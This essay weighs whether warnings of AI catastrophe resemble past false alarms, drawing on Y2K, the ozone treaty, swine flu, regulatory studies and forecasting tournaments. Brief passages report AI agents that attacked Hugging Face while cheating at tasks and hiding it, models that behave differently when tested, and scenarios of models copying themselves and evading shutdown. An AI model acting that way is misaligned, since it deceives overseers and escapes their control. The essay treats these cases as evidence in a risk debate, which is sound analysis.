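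The Palladium essay reports no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the decades when trains, mass production and electric light entered daily life, although the magazine would have had good reason to include such cases if they existed. The nearest thing was the "coal question", the idea that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it. Intellectuals discussed this, but the public took almost no notice.

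A past alarm is comparable to the AI warnings only if people who understood the technology explained how it could kill everyone. An obscure pamphlet that called the steam engine the end of mankind would not qualify, even if a historian found one. The fears about the Large Hadron Collider don't qualify either, because the physicists who understood the machine argued that it was safe, whereas some of the people who know most about AI are giving the warnings. Nuclear weapons come closer to meeting both conditions. There are therefore very few expert warnings of extinction to compare with, and the most important one, about nuclear weapons, is unresolved because the danger has not passed.

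Electricity better illustrates a different kind of alarm, the kind raised by people who stand to gain from being believed. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his rival's alternating current was deadly. Another of Alexander's readers suggested that most threats publicised by such people come to nothing. Edison's campaign fits that rule well. The rule may also apply to executives at AI companies, but not to Coxon, who resigned before his shares vested.

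### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Health and environmental regulation provides many more cases, and Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to count the false alarms among them. Their paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined critics' common complaint that the precautionary principle leads governments to regulate harmless things. Under this principle, governments should act against a suspected danger before the evidence is conclusive.

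The researchers searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of which came from a few works. They then compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific bodies. Where no international review existed, they used the conclusions of national agencies and journal articles.

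In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if the authorities had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. On the scale they borrowed from the UN's climate panel, high confidence starts at 67 per cent. The paper lists all the cases with their verdicts.

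| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, loss of the ozone layer, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| No regulation followed | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
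| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Only four cases, or just under 5 per cent, met both conditions. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

That percentage depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objected that, under this definition, an alarm could not count as false unless a government had acted on it. The objection is a good one for anyone deciding whether to believe a warning. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and led many British parents not to vaccinate their children, but it is not among the four false alarms because health agencies rightly kept recommending the vaccine. Some unregulated alarms were true, however, including the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of the women who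 used it.

The 32 unsettled cases make an even bigger difference, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer. A review that requires such proof will confirm few false alarms even if there are many. If every unsettled and unregulated alarm was false, the total would be 47 out of 88, or 53 per cent, which is more than ten times the published share.

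Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. There is some support for this in the list, which classes monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American regulators regard this flavour enhancer as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the finding that few of the alarms were false.

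The 88 cases are all warnings that critics had chosen to attack, so even a perfect classification of them would not produce the base rate that a listener needs. The list includes well-founded warnings about acid rain, the ozone layer and second-hand smoke, although one would expect warnings selected this way to be mostly false alarms. This is good evidence that people who dismiss alarms are often wrong, but it is not evidence about the much larger number of warnings that nobody attacked.

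The European Environment Agency, which published Hansen and Tickner's chapter, had earlier produced a collection with the opposite bias. All of its cases were dangers that governments had ignored despite warnings. Combining the two lists would not give a reliable base rate, because the share of false alarms would depend on how many cases each set of editors included.

The swine flu case also shows how a base rate can mislead. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of them died. Officials knew that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories of influenza cycles suggested that an epidemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million, and about 40 million people had the injection.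 The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

The officials judged the risk from past cases, as advocates of base rates recommend, but they had only a few epidemics to go on. Their alarm was false, but that does not make it unreasonable. The 1968 epidemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, about 29 times the price of the vaccine, and Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

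### How the choice of class changes the answer

None of the 88 cases involved a technology that might outthink its makers, so a different reference class might suit AI better. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff assembled several. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do most of the intellectual work that people can, and he considered a version more capable than any human. For each class, he calculated a starting estimate of the chance of extinction, before any arguments specific to AI. The table gives his weighted averages over fifty years.

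| Class | What he measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that died out as a result | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

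The first average is more than 1,200 times the last. Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got estimates for extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the exercise rough but thinks comparing classes at least shows what an opinion is based on. People who think first of what humans did to other animals will be much more worried than people who think first of asteroids.

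Some public estimates are above the top of his range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and about 20 per cent from Elon Musk. History alone does not support estimates this high, so they have to rest on arguments about AI itself.

Past inventions are the class closest to the sceptics' argument. No invention has ever caused human extinction, yet the average for this class is nearly 4 per cent. This is because Freitas-Groff began with an assumption that amounts to a 50 per cent chance of extinction, held with the weight of a single observation. After n threatening inventions that did not cause extinction, the estimate falls to

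0.5 / (n + 1)

He counted inventions both individually and in broad categories. The formula gives 6.25 per cent for seven inventions and 0.6 per cent for 81, which are close to the highest and lowest figures he reports for this class. Counting the same history in smaller units can therefore reduce the estimate tenfold.

The starting assumption matters even more. Someone who began at 1 per cent instead of 50, with the same weight, would end at about 0.1 per cent after seven inventions. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice. If a sceptic and a worrier apply the formula to the same inventions, most of their initial difference will remain.

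In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of past events to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, and that similarity is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20 per cent if it used a different set of past accidents, but it would still be good enough for insurance. When people feared in 2015 that Greece might leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could look at other withdrawals from international agreements. They argue that extinction by AI is much less like anything in the past, and that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents do not help anyone judge whether people can build a superintelligence or lose control of it. In their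 view, a government that restricted what people may do because of an estimate based on such events could not justify the restrictions to them.

If AI belongs to no reference class, both the forecasters' estimates and the sceptics' historical argument fail. Someone who holds this view cannot cite past alarms about overpopulation or railway madness as a reason to expect the warnings about AI to be false.

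Defenders of forecasting reply that governments already have to judge risks with no clear reference class, such as the chance that a war will turn nuclear. They argue that putting numbers on these risks helps people see where they disagree and what would change their minds. Suppose one person gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and another gives it 80 per cent. If the attack happened, the first person could, under Bayes' rule, raise their estimate of the chance of extinction as much as a hundredfold. The second could raise theirs by no more than a quarter, because they already thought the attack likely.

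This is a good reason to write estimates down and revise them, but it leaves open where the first estimate should come from, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint.

### Warnings about AI that people can check

Earlier warnings about AI are a closer match than those about saccharin or trains, and some are old enough to check. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, but held back the full version because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others, or automate spam. Two recent Brown University graduates released a copy that August, OpenAI released the original in November, and no widespread misuse followed. Anyone could use the copy, so OpenAI's delay probably does not explain why the harm did not occur.

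OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and had never claimed that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe. Its warning still looks like a false alarm about that particular model, but it was right, if early, about what such technology would be used for. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group in the AI Incident Database's latest roundup.

Warnings about elections had a clearer deadline, because countries with about half the world's population were due to vote in 2024. Many officials and commentators feared that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale. In one attempt that January, a recorded call imitating President Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. But nobody has produced good evidence that deepfakes decided a major election that year. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers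 had rated during the main election periods. That figure does not suggest that AI misinformation was widespread, though it covers only what the fact-checkers found, and Meta had an interest in a low number.

The more dramatic election warnings were therefore wrong about 2024. This counts against alarms about AI in general, but not especially against people who fear extinction, because many who warned about deepfakes were, like Ball, more concerned with present harms.

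Failed predictions of extinction are harder to find. One writer who is worried about AI noticed that people who accused safety campaigners of crying wolf never cited a specific failed prediction, and asked for examples on Twitter, but none of the replies contained one. Critics often point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and to the one-sentence statement on extinction that Moschella answered, but neither gave a date for a disaster. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong before 2043.

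The search was small and far from neutral, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal and most of the writer's followers were on the same side of the debate. The writer also refused to count proposals for regulation as predictions, which excluded some of the critics' best material. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, put models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level, Llama 2, for anyone to download. A proposed rule implies a judgement about where the danger begins, even though it is not a forecast, and the writer agreed that this threshold was too low.

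Having made no failed predictions is also a weak defence if the people giving the warnings avoid dates. The writer accepted this and said it would be fair to accuse the safety movement of crying wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years.

Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the predictions of the "doomer community" "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock names no particular prediction in the quoted passage, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Many of the best-known probability estimates also could not have been proved wrong yet. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, as reported by Axios, is consistent with decades passing without a catastrophe, and Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

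At least one kind of prediction has also partly come true. People who feared advanced AI had long argued that capable systems would cheat at their tasks and conceal it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both, as even the sceptical writers in Breakthrough Journal accept. The attack fell far short of extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that such predictions have almost always failed.

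Marcus makes a narrower, testable claim about timing. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that predictions of AGI within two to three years did not "pass the sniff test", because language models still failed at simple tasks such as counting letters and following the rules of chess. Those predictions expire in 2027 and 2028. If they fail, he will have been right about the timing, but he does not conclude that the danger is imaginary. He thinks even 10 or 20 years would be a short time to prepare, and he fears that people who have heard too many premature alarms will ignore a real one.

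## Warnings that prevent the harm they describe

Some alarms that people remember as false may have been true warnings that others acted on in time. The effect of a response is the difference between two amounts of harm:

effect of the response = harm without it − harm with it

Only one of these ever happens. Suppose two towns each build a flood wall and neither loses anyone in the next flood. Without the wall, 300 people would have died in one town and nobody in the other. The walls had completely different effects, but both towns record zero deaths. A quiet outcome therefore fits both a false alarm and a successful warning. This is the prevention paradox: a successful warning removes the evidence that it was right. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase for a different problem, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for each person who takes part.)

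Telling the two cases apart requires estimating the harm that did not happen. This is fairly easy for the American swine flu campaign of 1976.

### The epidemic that vaccination did not stop

Blood tests later showed that about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix had caught the new virus, but it stopped spreading there in February 1976. Vaccination began almost eight months later, on 1 October, so it cannot have ended the outbreak. It also cannot explain why no epidemic followed that winter, because more than 170 million Americans were not vaccinated, compared with about 40 million who were, and most other countries ran no such campaign. The virus did not spread among all these unvaccinated people, as a dangerous one would have.

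The campaign also did harm. Officials suspended it in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an immune attack on the nerves that can cause paralysis. Epidemiologists put the added risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases, and some of the patients died. Harm without the campaign would have been close to zero, so its net effect was about 400 additional cases of the syndrome.

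Nobody could reasonably say that the vaccine had prevented a disaster. The dispute over the "millennium bug" is much harder to settle.

### Places that prepared less for the year 2000

In the 1990s many computer programs still stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers feared that many systems would fail at once, and some people expected the end of civilisation. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international work on the problem, puts worldwide spending on checks and repairs at $300 billion to $500 billion, though he warns that the evidence for this range is poor. When 2000 arrived, there was little disruption.

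In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the Australian economist John Quiggin looked at places that had prepared less to infer what would have happened without extensive repairs. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. That November, a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Eastern Europe had done almost nothing, and many of America's 23 million small businesses were not ready. None of them suffered serious failures. Quiggin concluded that the repairs had prevented some fairly minor problems but that organisations had wasted most of the money. He thinks they should have waited for faults to appear before fixing them, except in a few critical systems.

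But Italy had made some repairs. Martyn Thomas reproduces estimates of what three countries spent in 1999, along with each country's number of telephone lines, a rough guide to how many computer systems it had.

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | About $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | About $97 |
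| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | About $38 |

On these figures, Italy spent half as much per line as the United States. The fact that Italy had little trouble at the new year is therefore weak evidence that repairs were unnecessary, but better evidence that Americans could have spent less. At Italy's rate, the United States would have saved about $17 billion in 1999 alone.

Countries that started late also benefited from work done elsewhere. Suppliers corrected their most widely used products, and automated tools cut the cost of repairs from $1 or $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare. Many organisations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

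Quiggin replies that borrowed repairs are hard to reconcile with the official view that somebody had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He adds that if borrowing worked so well, Australia could have done it too, instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. This is a strong argument against Australia's spending, but not against the whole world's, because somebody had to develop the tools before anyone could borrow them. We can learn from the low-spending countries what happens when one country does less while others do a great deal, but not what would have happened if no country had done anything.

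Defenders of the repairs also cited how much private companies had spent. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) quotes Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional inquiry, as saying that boards of directors would never have let companies squander hundreds of millions of dollars. But Quiggin points out that a manager who waited for faults risked blame and a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who repaired too much was unlikely to be punished. The spending therefore shows only that companies feared either the failures themselves or the blame and lawsuits that might follow.

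Even the harm that did occur is uncertain. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. One serious failure in Britain was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. A computer system in nine hospitals had been miscalculating the ages of pregnant women since January 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong test results. Some women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests.

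### A model of the world without the ozone treaty

Comparing countries in this way cannot show whether the treaty that protects the ozone layer worked, because all countries share one atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit these gases.

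In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) estimated what such limits had prevented. They simulated an atmosphere in which nobody had ever regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3 per cent a year. By 2020 the simulated atmosphere had 17 per cent less ozone than in 1980, and by 2065 it had 67 per cent less. Summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled across the northern mid-latitudes by 2060.

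In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, however, the loss was sudden. Ozone stayed constant there until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing by 2058. In 2050, about three years before the collapse began, a critic in that world who judged the danger by the tropical record would have had seven decades of reassuring measurements.

The simulation's chemistry is more reliable than its assumptions about people. Laboratory work and atmospheric observations support the chemistry, and scientists have observed the process that destroys the model's tropical ozone at work in the Antarctic ozone hole. The growth rate is much less certain. Production that grows by 3 per cent a year rises nearly sixfold in 60 years, but at 1 per cent it less than doubles. The simulation also assumes that no government would have reacted as people sunburned more easily each summer. The 67 per cent figure is therefore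 an estimate of the effect of uncontrolled production, which may be worse than what would have happened without this particular treaty.

According to *It's official*, a blog post about the study, the model also left out how extra CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, would have changed sea surface temperatures. It did not fully represent how more ultraviolet radiation would affect the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. The post still concludes that the world acted just in time.

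### Tests with the safeguard removed

A more direct way to find out what would have happened without a protection is to run the system without it. Engineers preparing for 2000 could do this by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired system. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down so that nobody could enter or leave, and the machines that recorded working hours stopped. In a similar test at a Swedish nuclear utility in 1998, the computers failed to recognise the date and shut down the reactor. Martyn Thomas also reports that a tenth of Visa card terminals could not handle cards expiring after 1999.

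These results are the best evidence that the bug was real, because they do not depend on how Italy fared. But tests also showed that some of the fears were excessive. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. A tenth of them used dates, and 4 per cent of those, about three controllers, had a fault. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. By the end of 1999, according to the Senate committee, tests implied a rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. The most apocalyptic predictions had relied on these chips failing, since nobody could repair them without replacing the equipment around them.

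A test of one plant cannot show what would happen if thousands of plants failed together. Many people had feared that each failure would cause others. Martyn Thomas thinks this did not happen partly because the largest companies had repaired their systems and partly because systems depended on one another less than people had supposed, neither of which Chrysler could have learned from its own test.

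The remaining disagreement about Y2K is mainly over how much money went on systems that did not need repair. Martyn Thomas calls Y2K a near miss but accepts that headline writers and people with their own agendas exaggerated the threat. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin still thinks that much of the effort was wasteful, but he agrees that systems that depended on correct dates needed repair. The Senate committee judged that what people knew in 1998 and early 1999 justified the American spending of about $100 billion. According to Slate, however, the committee avoided looking deeply into whether organisations had spent the money well.

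### Whether AI has a baseline without safeguards

Some critics of AI forecasts argue that nobody can define what would happen with AI if people made no effort to prevent harm. Astronomers can ask what an asteroid would do if left alone, and climate scientists can compare a policy with business as usual. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies must make it do what users want in order to sell it. It is therefore hard to imagine, let alone measure, a world in which developers made AI more capable without trying to make it controllable.

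This is a good objection to any single figure for the harm that all safety work has prevented. Training a model to follow instructions serves customers as well as safety, and without it there would be no comparable product. The same problem arose with Y2K, when many companies replaced old systems partly to get new features, and much of the money came from existing technology budgets. Engineers could still find out what one unrepaired system would do, and researchers can do the same for AI by examining one safeguard at a time.

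Some safeguards are easy to separate from product development because they make the product worse for the customer. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will sometimes frustrate an honest biologist. Cutting agents off from the internet during a test makes the test less realistic, and delaying a release reduces revenue. A measure serves safety alone if the company would drop it once the danger disappeared, and the baseline is then the same model without it. Outsiders sometimes supply that baseline, as the two graduates did when they released their copy of GPT-2 during OpenAI's delay.

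Developers also assess their own models without safeguards. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it can make capable attackers more dangerous. The company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift finding would stand even if nobody misused the released version, because it concerns the model without safeguards. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and an outside evaluator might reach a different conclusion.

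An assessment like this measures how much a model could add to an attack, but it doesn't estimate the number of attacks. Suppose that 200 groups a year try to make a weapon. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on its own and a 3 in 10,000 chance with a model that has no filter. A filter removes nine-tenths of the added risk. The expected number of attacks then falls from 0.06 to 0.024 a year, so the filter prevents about one attack every 28 years. The chance of a decade without an attack is 55 per cent without the filter and 79 per cent with it. Ten years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the filter had worked. Tests of the model with and without the filter would provide much better evidence, although someone would still have to estimate the number of groups.

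Testing is harder when the warning is about AI escaping human control. A company can turn off a filter, but it cannot remove the training that shaped a model's behaviour and still have the same model. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a clock with a date fault fails in a test just as it would in use. The test can also do damage, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

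The methods that worked for Y2K and ozone are also less useful for the worst outcomes. If companies with weak safeguards had more breaches than companies with strong ones, with similar models and numbers of tests, this would be good evidence that the safeguards worked. But a disaster that killed everyone would leave no better-protected country to compare, and researchers have no model of AI development as well tested as the models of ozone chemistry.

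### When prevention becomes an excuse

The Canberra Times reported that supporters of the Y2K repairs took the lack of breakdowns at the start of 2000 as proof that the investment had paid off, while sceptics took it as proof of waste. Quiggin noticed that supporters had run little risk of looking foolish, since they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. If they would also have claimed that a collapse proved them right, no outcome could have refuted them.

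Critics can protect their view from being disproved in the same way. One programmer who commented on Quiggin's blog post complained that journalists call preparation a waste of money when nothing happens, but ask why nobody saw the problem coming when people fail to prepare and something does happen. A critic of AI warnings who treats every year without a catastrophe as proof that safeguards were unnecessary makes it impossible to support the opposite view.

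How much credit a warner can claim when no disaster occurs depends on how likely they thought the response was to work. Suppose again that a reader gives even odds to a warner and a sceptic. This time the warner is certain of disaster unless the response works, and the sceptic is certain there is no danger. If no disaster occurs, the reader's belief in the warning should change as follows.

| Chance the warner gave the response of working | Belief in the warning after a quiet outcome |
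|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |

Someone who called a response hopelessly inadequate therefore cannot later credit it with preventing the harm. The people who told travellers to avoid Italy had predicted that its preparations would fail, so the lack of serious trouble there at new year counts against them. Their later explanation, that Italy had used other countries' repairs, may still be true, but it needs its own evidence, such as the falling cost of those repairs. Likewise, if the decade ends without a catastrophe and the AI companies' safety work has not improved, Coxon cannot cite that work as the reason.

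Someone who warns of a catastrophe could excuse a failed prediction by saying the warning prevented the harm. To avoid this, they have to say in advance what response would be enough, in terms outsiders can check. Unless Amodei specifies how much more work on safeguards would be enough, almost any new safeguard could explain a year without catastrophe.

People who warn of a harm should also say where and when it would appear without the protection. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to promote concern about Y2K, expected 35 per cent of the failures to occur in 1999, because many systems would start handling dates in 2000 before the new year. Some systems failed, including card terminals in Britain that December, and retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales. But Quiggin found no reports of failures in critical systems that year, even though some organisations had prepared badly. He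 argues that this was enough to show, before 2000, that severe failures were unlikely.

Someone warning about AI could name a level of capability, a set of safeguards, and the breaches they expect at a company that reaches that level without those safeguards. They should also say how many tests without a breach would lead them to lower their estimate, and by how much. If Amodei had done this, a company that ignored his advice and had no breaches by September 2027 would count against his warning, however careful its competitors had been.

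## Whether forecasting records show whom to believe

Few people who warn about AI have named the breaches they expect or the safeguards that would prevent them. But many have made other forecasts, and some of those can now be checked. Even if nobody can yet test their warnings against harm, their records on other questions might show how far to trust their judgement.

### How scoring rules grade a forecast

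One event cannot show whether a forecast of 70 per cent was right, so graders score many forecasts by how far each was from what happened, then average the scores. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, in its simplest form, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

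| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Both are proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70 per cent and reports it can expect a Brier score of

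0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Exaggerating to 90 per cent would worsen the expected Brier score to 0.25, and the expected logarithmic score from 0.61 to 0.76. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. The Brier score for that forecast is 1, and later successes can bring the forecaster's average down. The logarithmic penalty is infinite, so the average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

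### Two forecasters whom the scores barely separate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good score is no evidence that a forecaster handles very rare events well. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

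The numbers are so large because G's mistake is both rare and cheap. The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent, which make up one event in a hundred if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. On those events, G's expected Brier penalty is the square of the error, which cannot exceed 0.01², or 0.0001. Averaged over all forecasts, F's advantage is only about 0.00000033. Luck matters far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so after N forecasts luck still shifts the average by about

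√(0.1 / N)

With a trillion forecasts, the effect of luck falls to 0.00000032, about the size of F's advantage. The logarithmic score penalises the mistake more heavily, by about 0.000025 per forecast, so the effect of luck shrinks to about that size after roughly a hundred million forecasts.

The demonstration also assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their identical scores on 99 events in a hundred would cancel out. About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1 per cent. A tester could also ignore the scores and collect events to which G had given a 1 per cent chance. If none of 400 such events happened, the rule of three would put their average chance below 0.75 per cent, so G's figure would be too high.

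Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". But in practice, hardly anyone has hundreds of resolved forecasts of rare disasters. Even someone who did could be wrong about extinction after being right about the other 399 events, because extinction may have little in common with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates, because it heavily penalises giving too low a probability to something that happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 per cent. A proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average, 3.4 per cent, but they suggest that the middle value, 0.1 per cent, may be closer to what people mean by a belief. This objection is weaker than their first. If the forecaster's view is sound, such events would happen about 3.4 per cent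 of the time, so reporting the average isn't exaggeration.

### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to measure opinion on these risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The institute, which studies how to improve predictions, says it brought together 169 people and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records of predicting events such as political crises.

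In a forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Their medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were 2.13 and 12 per cent. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a far higher threshold than the 50 deaths in some AI laws. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate.

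By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI advances that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
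| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in language models probably caused all four, so the true ratio may be closer to 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the two groups' averages.

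Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such lead. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. In climate technology, experts made the opposite mistake, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. People who expect rapid progress in their own field will look like good forecasters only when the field speeds up.

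The tournament's participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, however, they did no better than if they had simply predicted no change or a continuation of current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. This seriously limits the use of such scores for judging warnings, because someone who always predicts no change will do well on every question about a disaster until it happens.

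The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views about the long run. A reader who trusted only the most accurate quarter of participants would therefore have no clear reason to become more or less worried. But 38 questions, only some of them about AI, might be too few to reveal a modest relationship. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

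### What would change the forecasters' minds

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had never properly understood each other. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

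By the end of the discussions, the two groups could state each other's arguments well but still disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Some of the change had nothing to do with the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously. The institute had chosen participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap does not show how divided experts are in general.

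The participants then looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. The table shows four that would tend to raise concern. Before the participants considered these events, the median estimates were about 25 per cent for the concerned group and 0.1 per cent for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk estimate if it happens: concerned | Risk estimate if it happens: sceptics |
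|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The computing power needed to match the best performance in a major field of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| Developers disable a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |

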